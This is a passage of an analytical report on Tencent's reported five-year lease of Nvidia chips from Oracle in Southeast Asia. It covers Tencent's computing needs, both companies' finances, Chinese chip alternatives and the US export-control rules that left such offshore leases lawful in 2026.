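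The public evidence fits either a correctly reported lease of older chips or a misreported lease of newer ones. Older chips are somewhat more likely, because an ordinary five-year rate for H100s or H200s would explain the price without assuming that the FT's sources were mistaken or that Oracle was losing money.

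## Why Tencent needed chips abroad

Tencent could afford far more AI chips than it could get in China. In 2026 it was training larger Hunyuan models, adding AI agents to its products and renting out computing power, all of which relied on the same limited supply. Renting abroad gave it access to chips that the US government would not let it buy, without needing the Chinese government's permission to import them.

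### Larger models and more agents

Tencent was behind its main Chinese rivals for much of the year. In August it was the only one of China's biggest technology companies without a flagship model at the frontier, according to The Next Web's *Tencent's AI compute bill outgrew its cash flow*. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max had topped several rankings. Tencent had hedged by investing in DeepSeek and building its V4 model into Tencent products. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, played down the lag in June, calling the race a "long-term game" (Deng 2026, *Tencent's AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a 'long-term game'*).

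Tencent planned to train bigger models, which takes more computing power. More chips would not necessarily have closed the gap, since the much smaller Chinese company Moonshot had matched the industry's leaders with far fewer resources. Tencent released Hy3, the third generation of Hunyuan, in July and Hy4 on 4 November, the day the FT reported that Oracle had cancelled the lease. Hy4 has as many parameters as its preview version, but Tencent trained it on a much larger scale, according to IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026). Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, which compares models on agent tasks. Tencent had probably not begun using Oracle's chips, so it seems to have trained Hy4 without them, and the lease would have mattered more for later models.

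Agents were also increasing the computing power Tencent needed to run its models. Its office agent, WorkBuddy, had more than 10 million daily users by November, and they used over 100 trillion tokens a day, according to Tencent's third-quarter results. That is about 10 million tokens per user per day, while a chatbot's reply typically uses a few hundred. When Tencent added Hy4 to WorkBuddy, many users reached their limits on the first day and the company raised capacity tenfold, IT168 reported.

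By a rough calculation, processing 100 trillion tokens in a day could take about 70,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed. This assumes that all the tokens go through Hy4 flash, a cheaper model that Tencent released on 16 November, which has 224 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion of them for each token. At two operations per parameter, the total is 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The real number of chips could be much lower, because an agent rereads the same documents and instructions at each step and the software can reuse most of the earlier calculations. It could also be higher, because some users choose larger models.

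Tencent has a second agent, Xiaowei, inside WeChat. In November 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, described a "blue-sky scenario" in which an agent would carry out many tasks for WeChat users, according to Sun. A small test began in June 2026, and by November Xiaowei had 30 million daily users, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). That is about 2% of WeChat's 1.45 billion monthly accounts, and Lau said Tencent meant to offer the agent to all of them.

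Running Xiaowei for people in China from Oracle's data centers would have been awkward, because an agent inside WeChat handles personal data and Chinese law restricts sending such data abroad. Tencent could more easily have used the chips to help Xiaowei indirectly, by training models in Southeast Asia and keeping its chips in China for its users there.

Tencent's rivals were renting abroad too. Nscale, a British cloud company, made nearly 75% of its 2025 sales to ByteDance, according to Dina. ByteDance and Alibaba also had large data center operations in Southeast Asia, ChinaTechNews wrote.

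### Training first, rental last

Tencent's executives planned to use new computing power first for training models, then for running them and only later for rental, an order that put the uses with the highest expected return first. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, told analysts in August that Tencent could earn a "decent return in an immediate timeframe" by renting out all its computing power, The Next Web reported. He expected the company's own models to earn more over the longer term. Lau said the option to rent protected investors because, in the worst case, Tencent could rent out its equipment and recover the cost.

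Tencent already had this priority in November 2025, when Lau said that it used AI chips itself before renting them out if they were scarce, Mo and Goh reported in *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*. But Tencent did not follow this order strictly. 智东西 reported that Tencent's revenue from renting out AI chips rose by more than 30% in the third quarter of 2026, while the company was still training Hy4.

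Lau's fallback would have been less dependable for chips leased from Oracle. Tencent could have rented them out only if the contract allowed it, and would have recovered its costs only while customers were willing to pay more than about $1.60 per chip-hour, as they were in 2026. But Lau expected equipment prices to fall substantially in 2028, according to Yicai Global, and cheaper equipment usually brings rents down. The lease would have run until about 2031, so Tencent risked paying more than the market rate in the later years. It may have accepted this risk because it needed the chips soon or could not get so many on a shorter contract.

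### What Tencent was spending

Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was 52.8 billion yuan, up 176% from a year earlier and 65% from the first quarter, according to its *Announcement of the Results* (2026). In the third quarter it rose to 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion). That was 527% more than a year earlier, partly because a chip shortage had held down spending in 2025. Alibaba's capital spending in the third quarter was 50.5 billion yuan, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). Alibaba had pledged more than $50 billion for AI infrastructure over three years, while Tencent had set no multi-year target.

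These figures probably leave out most of what Tencent paid to rent chips. ChinaTechNews attributed the second-quarter jump in capital spending mainly to advance payments for computing power and data centers. But Tencent counts its prepayments for computing power in operating cash flow, where companies normally record the cost of services. Payments for equipment a company will own normally go under investment. So at least a large part of the prepayments was probably for rented computing power.

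John Lo partly attributed Tencent's negative free cash flow in the second quarter to these prepayments. Tencent (2026) gave a breakdown for that quarter, and TMTPost's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026) lists the same items for the third quarter. The prepayment figures below are the difference between free cash flow with and without the prepayments.

| Billion yuan | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
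|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations, after prepayments | 52.7 | 2.6 |
| Payments for capital spending | −59.3 | −65.1 |
| Payments for media content | −5.0 | −4.6 |
| Payments on lease liabilities | −2.2 | −2.0 |
| Free cash flow | −13.8 | −69.1 |
| Prepayments for computing power | 51.4 | 86.0 |
| Free cash flow without prepayments | 37.6 | 16.9 |

The reported upfront payment to Oracle was about $2.1 billion, or some 14 billion yuan. If Tencent made it in the second quarter, as the FT's account implies, it was slightly more than 25% of the company's prepayments that quarter, and free cash flow would have been about zero without it. Tencent did not name the suppliers, but said the prepaid computing power was for improving Hunyuan, running WorkBuddy and its coding agent CodeBuddy, adding AI to WeChat and other products, and serving cloud customers.

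The FT called the second-quarter figure Tencent's first negative free cash flow in more than a decade, while Caixin's *Tencent Shares Fall as AI Spending Squeezes Profit* (2026) called it the first since 2019. The two may have defined free cash flow differently. Tencent's shares fell more than 5% the next morning. Its new AI products also lowered adjusted operating profit by 10.5 billion yuan in the second quarter and 15.2 billion in the third.

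Tencent could still afford the Oracle lease, whose average cost of $1.4 billion a year (about 9.4 billion yuan) was a little over 1% of its annual revenue. But it went from having 146.9 billion yuan more cash than debt at the end of March to having 13.7 billion yuan more debt than cash at the end of September. Mitchell told analysts in November that cash spending would stay near its peak through 2027 and then probably decline, according to Yicai Global.

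### Which Nvidia chips Tencent could get at home

In the third quarter of 2025, Tencent's capital spending fell 24% to 13 billion yuan, even though demand for AI was growing. Management said the supply of AI chips had changed, not the company's strategy, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*. Tencent was still using Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips abroad, but a chip shortage limited its growth in mainland China.

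The US and Chinese governments both contributed to the shortage. The US barred sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, and China discouraged companies from buying some of the weaker ones that the US allowed. The speeds below compare each chip with an H100 on the arithmetic common in training.

| Nvidia chip | Speed | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | Allowed again from mid-2025 | Told companies to suspend Nvidia purchases in August 2025 |
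| H100 | 1 | Barred since 2022 | |
| H200 | 1, with more memory | Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales | Considered requiring buyers to get approval |
| B200 | A little over 2 | Trump ruled out Blackwell sales in November 2025 | |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. The chip has fast memory but slow arithmetic, so it is much better at running models than at training them. Weeks after Nvidia reached a deal with Trump to sell AI chips in China, the country's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to stop buying from Nvidia (Liu, 2025, *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns*). The regulator cited security concerns, but limits on Nvidia also bring customers to Chinese chipmakers.

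The H200 was a bigger concession, since it is good enough to train large models. But within weeks of Trump's decision there were reports that Chinese regulators might make each buyer seek approval, according to Benzinga's *Tencent Taps Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips Through Japan Cloud Deal* (2025). Some H200s still reached Chinese buyers, including roughly 10,000 that Tencent had reportedly received by August 2026. Even at an assumed high price of $40,000 each, these would have cost about 2.7 billion yuan, or 2% of Tencent's capital spending in the second and third quarters. Nearly all of that spending must therefore have gone to other things, such as Chinese chips, memory, servers and buildings. Tencent had reportedly agreed to buy $3 billion of memory from the Chinese manufacturer CXMT.

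Illegal imports were another source of Nvidia chips in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives SemiAnalysis's estimate that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in the country. That is at least five times the likely power of the chips in the Oracle lease. No public evidence connects Tencent to this trade, and Tencent would have a lot to lose from it because it is a listed company that depends on foreign investors and suppliers.

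Tencent could not avoid the problem by buying chips for its own data centers in Jakarta or elsewhere, because since 2023 the US licensing rules have also covered sales abroad to companies headquartered in China. A lease avoided both those rules and China's import limits, and it could also provide better chips. Zuhair reports in *China's Tencent Gains Access to the "Banned" NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 AI Chips* that an analyst at Bernstein Research thought Chinese companies might keep renting abroad even once they could buy the H200 at home, because the B200 and B300 are considerably faster.

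### What Chinese chips could replace

Chinese chips could take over much of the work of running models. Mitchell said in November that Tencent could run its models on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, Ganglani reported. Each chip could produce far more tokens than Mitchell had expected a year earlier. Much of the gain came from the models. A task on Hy4 flash costs a twentieth of what it costs on Hy4, according to IT168. A model that uses only 12 billion parameters per token needs little arithmetic, so a small group of slower chips can serve it well.

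Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. Thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks, so one slow connection or faulty chip can delay the others. Most training software was also written for Nvidia chips, so engineers need time to adapt it to other hardware and find the errors that appear there.

Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, has come fairly close to Nvidia's older products. Its Ascend 910C, from 2025, is rated at about 780 trillion operations a second, roughly four fifths of the figure for Nvidia's H100 and a third of that for the B200. Huawei makes up for some of the difference by linking 384 chips into one system, which uses much more electricity than an equally fast Nvidia system. US export controls also limit Huawei's output by keeping the most advanced manufacturing equipment out of China.

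Tencent has other domestic suppliers, including Enflame, a Shanghai chipmaker in which it has invested. Enflame has mostly sold chips for running models, so it could ease the shortage but not replace the chips Tencent wanted for training. Tencent also designs some chips itself. It was developing the Canghai V2 for its own work while forming closer partnerships with Chinese suppliers, according to DIGITIMES's *Tencent takes dual-track AI chip route with Canghai V2 and domestic partnerships* (2026).

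Alibaba is more confident about training on Chinese chips. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that chips from its own division, T-Head, could already fully support training "ultra-large-scale" models. Alibaba has a reason to praise the chips, because it plans to list T-Head in Hong Kong. But Wu also said that production would not increase substantially until 2027 or 2028. If Wu is right about what the chips can do, the main difficulty is making enough of them, and Tencent would still have needed foreign chips in the meantime.

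Tencent's executives gave some of the best evidence of what the foreign chips were for on 18 November, after the US had announced its remote access rule. Lau said the restrictions had reduced the advanced computing power that Chinese companies could rent or build abroad, and that Tencent would need longer to train its next Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," Lau said. Mitchell expected no effect on the cloud business, which mostly involved running models. The statement about training is more credible, because executives have an obvious reason to reassure investors about cloud revenue but little reason to volunteer that their next model will be late.

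It fits the Oracle lease only loosely, because the chips were to be spread over several sites. The chips would have been more useful for the smaller jobs involved in developing a large model, such as testing new designs on small models first.

### The earlier lease in Japan

Tencent's smaller lease from the Japanese neocloud Datasection became public in December 2025, when the FT reported that Tencent was using Nvidia B200s in a data center near Osaka. Datasection was a marketing services company until it moved into AI infrastructure in 2024. The FT's sources said Tencent was the customer, through a third party, for most of Datasection's contracts, worth more than $1.2 billion in all.

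Tencent told the FT that its use of cloud services was "transparent and legal" and that it complied with all applicable laws. As in the Oracle case, the account of the contracts came from unnamed people, but Datasection's pricing offers some support for it. At the $3.09 per chip-hour in Datasection's contract for 5,000 B200s, $1.2 billion would pay for about 14,800 chips for three years, nearly all of Datasection's initial 15,000. The reported total is therefore consistent with the number of chips, which is not clearly true of the Oracle figures.

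| | Datasection | Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Much of an initial 15,000 | About 100,000 |
| Model | Nvidia Blackwell, including the B200 | Not disclosed |
| Reported value | More than $1.2 billion | About $7 billion |
| Length | Three years, with optional extensions | Five years |
| Location | Mainly Japan and Australia | Several sites in Southeast Asia |
| Contract | Through a third party | Directly with Oracle, as far as is known |
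| Upfront payment | Not reported | About 30% |

The Oracle lease covered nearly seven times as many chips for almost six times as much money. Its term was also longer, so it covered about 11 times as many chip-hours. Oracle's 100,000 chips would have had nearly seven times the computing power of the 15,000 B200s if they were also B200s, but only about three times as much if they were H100s, as the low price suggests.

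The Datasection arrangement suited Tencent, which wanted to attract little attention, because its name did not have to appear in the supplier's contracts. But it depended on a small provider. Datasection's shares had dropped from their highs by December, as investors worried about its spending and a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls) questioned whether it was complying with regulations. Datasection hoped to expand to more than 100,000 Nvidia processors across Japan, Australia and possibly Europe, according to Benzinga, while Oracle offered Tencent about that many in a single contract.

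## What Oracle stood to gain

The lease would have brought Oracle an average of $1.4 billion a year, with about $2.1 billion of the total due at the start. The upfront payment would have helped, because Oracle was spending far more on data centers than its business brought in. But Tencent would have been a small customer by Oracle's standards, and Oracle had cheaper ways to raise cash than renting out chips below the market rate.

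### How Oracle makes money from AI chips

Oracle leases much of the space for its AI cloud from other companies and fills it with servers. It usually has a customer before it builds. Oracle (2026) announced in February that it would raise money to add capacity to meet contracted demand from customers including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and TikTok. Oracle pays for the chips, memory and network equipment, partly with borrowed money, and earns the cost back over several years.

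Oracle bears most of the costs before it earns the revenue. It records revenue evenly over a cloud contract or as the customer uses the service, according to its annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2026). If chips arrive late, it can end up paying to run a data center that earns nothing. Its building leases also tend not to match the length of its customers' contracts. At the end of November 2025, Oracle had $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. If a customer leaves one of these buildings after a five-year contract, Oracle still owes at least ten years of rent.

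A fast-growing provider can run short of cash even if every contract is profitable. Suppose each project costs $5 billion in equipment and, starting the next year, brings in $1.5 billion a year after electricity, rent and staff. Over five years the project earns $7.5 billion, a profit of $2.5 billion before interest. The table shows a provider that doubles its new projects each year and then stops expanding.

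| Year | New projects | Equipment ($ billion) | Income from earlier projects ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1.5 | −8.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 | 4.5 | −15.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 10.5 | +10.5 |

Oracle told investors in October to expect a similar pattern. It forecast that capital spending would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, and that free cash flow would be positive from the second half of fiscal 2028 and exceed $30 billion the year after, according to Reuters' *Oracle expects to turn cash flow positive* (2026) and a later Reuters story. (Oracle's fiscal year ends on 31 May, so fiscal 2027 began in June 2026.) The forecast depends on customers paying for the full length of their contracts.

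### Spending, backlog and debt

Oracle's capital spending more than doubled in fiscal 2026. The table combines figures from the annual report with first-quarter results from Oracle (2026) and Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. First-quarter capital spending is the difference between the other two cash figures.

| $ billion | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | June to August 2026 |
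|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 20.8 | 32.0 | 23 |
| Capital spending | 21.2 | 55.7 | About 28 |
| Free cash flow | −0.4 | −23.7 | −5.4 |
| Backlog at the end of the period | 138 | 638 | 664 |

Oracle's backlog, which is contracted revenue it has not yet recorded, was $664 billion. That was more than seven times the $90 billion of revenue Oracle expected for fiscal 2027.

In the first quarter, Oracle collected more cash from operations than its revenue of $19.3 billion, partly because many software customers pay for a year of support at that time. But cash from operations was about $8 billion in the same quarter of 2025, so much of the increase probably came from AI customers paying in advance.

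Oracle planned to spend up to $95 billion in fiscal 2027, according to TechChannel News' *Oracle plans up to $95b in fiscal 2027 capex*. The company expected customers to repay $20 billion to $25 billion of that and would cover about $70 billion itself.

Oracle's debt had passed $100 billion by March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). It issued $43 billion of notes in fiscal 2026 and paid $4.6 billion in interest. On 28 October it promised to raise no more than another $20 billion through fiscal 2030. *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that five days later Oracle set out to raise the whole amount, half from new shares and half from notes.

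The notes were expensive for Oracle. The table compares their interest rates, reported in EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026), with those on similar notes Oracle sold in February.

| Notes due in | Sold in February 2026 | Sold in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 4.55% | 7.00% |
| 2031 | 4.95% | 7.45% |
| 2033 | 5.35% | 7.85% |
| 2036 (February) or 2037 (November) | 5.70% | 8.00% |
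| 2046 | 6.55% | 8.65% |

The 8.65% rate applied to only $1.5 billion of the notes, and the average across all five was about 7.8%. Rates on notes of every length had risen by more than two percentage points in nine months. Some of the increase may reflect higher interest rates for all borrowers, but lenders had also become more worried about Oracle.

The price of insuring Oracle's debt had reflected that worry earlier. Lenders can insure against a borrower's default by buying credit default swaps. In early December 2025, five years of cover on Oracle cost about 1.28% of the insured amount per year, the most since 2009. Two months later, Oracle could still sell five-year notes at under 5%, so cover probably cost considerably more by November 2026.

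### The lease in proportion

The $7 billion lease was worth about 1% of Oracle's backlog. It averaged $1.4 billion a year, which was less than 2% of Oracle's expected revenue for fiscal 2027 and about 5% of its cloud infrastructure business's annualized first-quarter revenue.

The lease looks larger when measured in chips. Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered more than 300,000 AI chips to customers since the end of May, so Tencent's 100,000 equaled about a month of deliveries. Oracle added 850 megawatts of data center capacity in its first quarter, and Tencent's chips would probably have needed a fifth to a third of that.

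The upfront payment of $2.1 billion would have covered about a week of Oracle's capital spending at the first-quarter rate. If it had replaced 20-year borrowing at 8.65%, it would have saved Oracle about $180 million a year in interest. That is the highest estimate, because shorter-term rates were lower. At the November rate on notes due in 2031, when the lease would have ended, the saving would have been about $156 million a year. The lease was probably signed in the first half of 2026, and at the February rate on notes due in 2031, the saving would have been only $104 million.

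The annual saving would also have shrunk over time. If Oracle had credited the payment evenly against Tencent's bills, it would have held about half the money on average. The total saving over five years would have been about $260 million at February's rate and $450 million at 8.65%, or 4% to 6% of the lease's value.

Another advantage of a prepayment over a loan is that Oracle repays it with computing power instead of cash. Oracle wanted to keep the investment-grade credit rating that most large lenders look for, and advance payments let it expand with less borrowing. According to Oracle, customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of the hardware in its large AI contracts by the end of May. Tencent's payment would have been less than 3% of that.

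Oracle's accounts may already include Tencent's money. Cash from operations in fiscal 2026 included $4.6 billion of customer prepayments made so far ahead that accounting rules treat them partly as loans. Oracle doesn't name those customers, but Tencent's $2.1 billion could be nearly half of that sum if it paid in April or May. A June payment would have arrived in Oracle's next fiscal year.

### OpenAI and the value of another customer

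Oracle relies heavily on OpenAI, which loses money. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power over roughly five years. If all of that is still outstanding, it makes up about 45% of Oracle's backlog. Microsoft and Amazon also sell to AI companies, but they have much more revenue from other businesses.

If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe rent on the buildings and interest on the debt. It could rent the chips to others, but a customer that large would probably fail only if demand for AI had weakened overall, and chip rents would then be low. Oracle warned in its annual report that a few large customers account for much of its AI cloud business and that some customers may have a lot of debt.

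Tencent was a financially safer customer. It is very profitable and could easily have afforded the lease, and the upfront payment would have protected Oracle further. But the lease was too small to reduce Oracle's dependence on OpenAI much. Adding $7 billion to a $657 billion backlog would have lowered OpenAI's share by about half a percentage point.

The chance of winning larger contracts later may have mattered more to Oracle than the $7 billion. Tencent prepaid its suppliers about $7.7 billion for computing power in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Even a modest share of that spending would have made Tencent one of Oracle's more important customers outside the United States.

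Tencent also posed a political risk that most of Oracle's large customers did not. In its annual report, filed in June, Oracle warned, without mentioning Tencent, that export controls could stop it from serving customers because of their "jurisdiction of incorporation, ownership, control or other ties to restricted jurisdictions". Companies list many risks that never materialize, but Oracle evidently knew that the US government could object to a customer's nationality as well as its location.

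### Sites and Chinese customers in Southeast Asia

Oracle's plans in the region center on the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, and the Indonesian island of Batam, about 20 kilometers south of Singapore. Singapore has good network connections but little spare land or electricity. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and has allowed only limited additions since 2022, so developers have built many data centers in Johor instead.

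Oracle announced a plan in 2024 to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. At the price Datasection paid for its B200s, 100,000 of them would have cost about $5.4 billion, more than 80% of the planned investment. So if Tencent was to rent new chips, Oracle must have been spending much more in the region than it had announced, or using sites outside Malaysia too.

Oracle planned to rent space from DayOne for its Batam site. If Tencent's chips had been split between Johor and Batam, the two sites would have been less than about 100 kilometers apart. A signal would have taken half a millisecond or less to travel between them, a tenth of the delay between Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta. Tencent would still have needed very large undersea connections to train one model across both sites.

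Oracle already had a large Chinese customer in ByteDance, TikTok's owner. It had built up its Johor business around ByteDance, according to SemiAnalysis, and The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was also renting advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. Oracle has hosted American users' data for TikTok since 2022, and in January 2026 it took a 15% stake in the joint venture that runs TikTok's US business. Oracle's list of large customers includes "TikTok", which could therefore mean the American venture, ByteDance's business elsewhere or both.

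Oracle already knew how to run large clusters for a Chinese company outside China and had suppliers and staff nearby, which made Tencent a natural customer. A second Chinese tenant would have made the regional business less dependent on ByteDance, but the political risk would have remained, since one change in US rules could affect both customers.

### A cheap sale or ordinary business

Oracle was short of cash, asked for 30% upfront and accepted a price that Downing estimated at 43% below standard rental rates. It may have accepted the low price to get money quickly. Higher borrowing costs and the $20 billion funding round in November make this seem more plausible.

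But that funding round came after the lease was signed, probably by several months. In the first half of the year, Oracle could still borrow cheaply, and in February investors wanted to buy far more of its securities than it was selling. On 31 May it had $31.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and an unused $10 billion credit line. It then sold $20 billion of shares between June and August. With those resources, Oracle had little reason to accept a much lower price to get $2.1 billion.

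The discount would also have cost Oracle far more than it saved. Downing's estimate implies a standard rate of $2.80 per chip-hour, which would have made the lease worth about $12.3 billion. Oracle would have given up $5.3 billion of revenue over five years to save less than $500 million in interest. Even selling shares on November's terms would have been much cheaper. Those shares sold for $116, against a closing price of $130.67 the previous Friday, so the discount to buyers on a $2.1 billion sale would have been about $270 million.

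The chip model creates another problem for the bargain explanation. If Oracle had to buy new B200s for Tencent, the upfront payment would have covered less than 40% of their cost. Oracle would have had to find about $3.3 billion more, making its cash shortage worse at first. The payment would have left Oracle with spare cash only if it already owned the chips or could get them for much less. In that case they were probably older chips, for which $1.60 per chip-hour was close to an ordinary five-year price.

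A long lease at that price could have been very profitable for Oracle, given the age of the chips. Electricity for 100,000 H100s would have cost roughly $750 million over five years, leaving more than $6 billion for rent, repairs, staff and profit on chips that Oracle had already bought. Tencent would also have taken on the risk of the chips becoming obsolete by 2031, when the H100 would be nine years old.

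Upfront payment was normal for Oracle by then, and the 30% it requested was modest compared with its other large AI contracts. Most of the growth in its backlog between December 2025 and May 2026 came from large AI contracts in which customers prepaid for the chips or supplied their own. In March, Doug Kehring, then Oracle's top finance executive, described this approach as "the uncoupling of CapEx with capital requirements from Oracle". Oracle signed more than $30 billion of further AI contracts between June and August and said that, because of how it had structured them, it would not need to raise more capital.

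Ordinary business is therefore the better explanation. Oracle's finances may well explain why it asked for money upfront, but not why the price was 43% below the market. Oracle may have lowered its price somewhat to win Tencent as a customer, as it reportedly did in other large deals in 2025.

### How the shares reacted

Oracle's shares barely moved on 1 October, the first trading day after the FT reported the lease, according to Investor's Business Daily, which Dina cited. They had fallen 29.5% since the start of the year. The small reaction was reasonable given the size of the deal. A 25% profit on the lease would have been $1.75 billion over five years, less than 0.5% of Oracle's market value, which was at least $375 billion at its late-October share price. The shares often moved more than that in a day.

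Investors reacted much more strongly to news about how Oracle would pay for its expansion:

| Date in 2026 | News | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Capital spending plan above forecasts, nearly $40 billion to raise | Down 8.9% after hours |
| 1 October | First trading day after the report of the lease | Little change |
| 28 October | Cash flow targets and the $20 billion limit on new financing | Up more than 8% in the afternoon |
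| 2 November | Plan to raise the whole $20 billion | Down 3.5% before the market opened |

The June figure comes from Reuters' *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026) and the November figure from Reuters' *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026). *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (Dina, 2026) reports that the rise reached 14% on 28 October. The limit had reassured investors that Oracle would not keep borrowing and selling shares. The shares fell when Oracle used up the limit within days. In *Oracle to sell US$20 billion in stocks and bonds as concerns grow*, Hess (2026) took the fall as a sign that investors were growing wary of debt taken on ahead of AI revenue.

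Any effect of the cancellation is hard to isolate. It became public on 4 November, the day Oracle's sale of new shares was due to close and two days after Oracle had priced them well below the market. Stan, reporting the cancellation, mentioned only that the shares had roughly halved over the past year. That decline began before the lease became public and had much more to do with Oracle's spending and debt than with Tencent.

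## Why the lease was lawful in October 2026

US rules restricted sending advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but under the lease the chips would have stayed in Oracle's data centers and Tencent would have used them over a network. BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power this way was not an export. ChinaTechNews wrote in October that US rules still permitted offshore leases, as the FT had reported. This permission had limits, mainly on military uses, and depended partly on BIS's decision not to enforce a rule it had never formally withdrawn.

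### How export controls attach to a chip

BIS regulates exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change who has an item or what it is used for within a foreign country. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but BIS can still control them because they are products of American technology and software.

Whether one of these events needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. An H100 going to Shenzhen needs a license because of its destination. The same chip going to Tencent's own data center in Jakarta needs one because of the buyer. If Nvidia sold the chip to Oracle for a data center in Malaysia, neither reason applied in October 2026. But Nvidia would still have needed a license if it knew someone would use the chip to design nuclear weapons.

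BIS reviews some license applications with a presumption of approval and others case by case, so a license requirement is not always a ban. For Chinese buyers of the best AI chips, however, BIS has mostly applied a presumption of denial, which in practice comes close to a ban.

Remote use did not fit any of the three events, because the chip stays in the same place, it keeps the same owner, and only data crosses the border. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion (an official answer about how its rules apply) concluding that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to those rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS similarly let foreign customers use a program on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled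 technology.

A typical cloud customer in 2009 rented a few servers to run a website or a simulation. BIS had set no upper limit, so the same reasoning covered a lease of 100,000 AI chips.

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS decides which AI chips to control mainly by their total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same result. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. The calculation excludes the speedup from skipping some of the zeros in a model, which doubles the speeds Nvidia advertises.

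The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. It prevents a manufacturer from avoiding the controls by selling several small chips instead of a large one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the thresholds for two groups of data center chips:

| Group | First way to qualify | Second way to qualify |
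|---|---|---|
| Stricter controls | TPP of at least 4,800 | TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 |
| Lighter controls | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The next table applies the formula to the manufacturers' specifications. It includes memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, because BIS added a limit on it in 2026.

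| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

Nvidia designed its products closely around the thresholds. The H20, for example, has a TPP just under 2,400 and a density of about 2.9, so it falls outside both groups. BIS wrote directly to Nvidia in April 2025 to require a license for it anyway, but the government allowed sales again that summer.

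The undisclosed chip model matters less for the law than for the price, because any of the likely models has a total processing performance (TPP) well above 4,800. If all 100,000 chips were H100s, their combined TPP would have been about 1.6 billion.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a license to send advanced AI chips to China, to keep China from using them for weapons, military planning and surveillance. The rule at first covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its chips and sold them in China as the A800 and H800.

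The 2022 controls also depended mainly on where a chip was going, so a Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary in an uncontrolled country. BIS wrote in 2025 that credible public reports had identified Chinese companies doing this.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) addressed both problems in October 2023. It replaced the connection-speed test with the thresholds for TPP and density, and it extended the controls to dozens more countries. Sellers also now needed a license to send the chips anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. That group is the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, and it includes China. This rule kept Tencent from simply buying chips for Jakarta.

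But BIS applied the headquarters test to the company that received the chips, which in a lease is the cloud provider. BIS knew about this gap, and in the same 2023 rule it asked the public how to deal with Chinese companies that rented computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training certain large models. It had not completed that rule when the Biden administration ended a year later.

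### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration came closest to regulating offshore leases in its last week, with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Under the rule, chips in the stricter group needed a license for every country, with exceptions for buyers that BIS considered low-risk.

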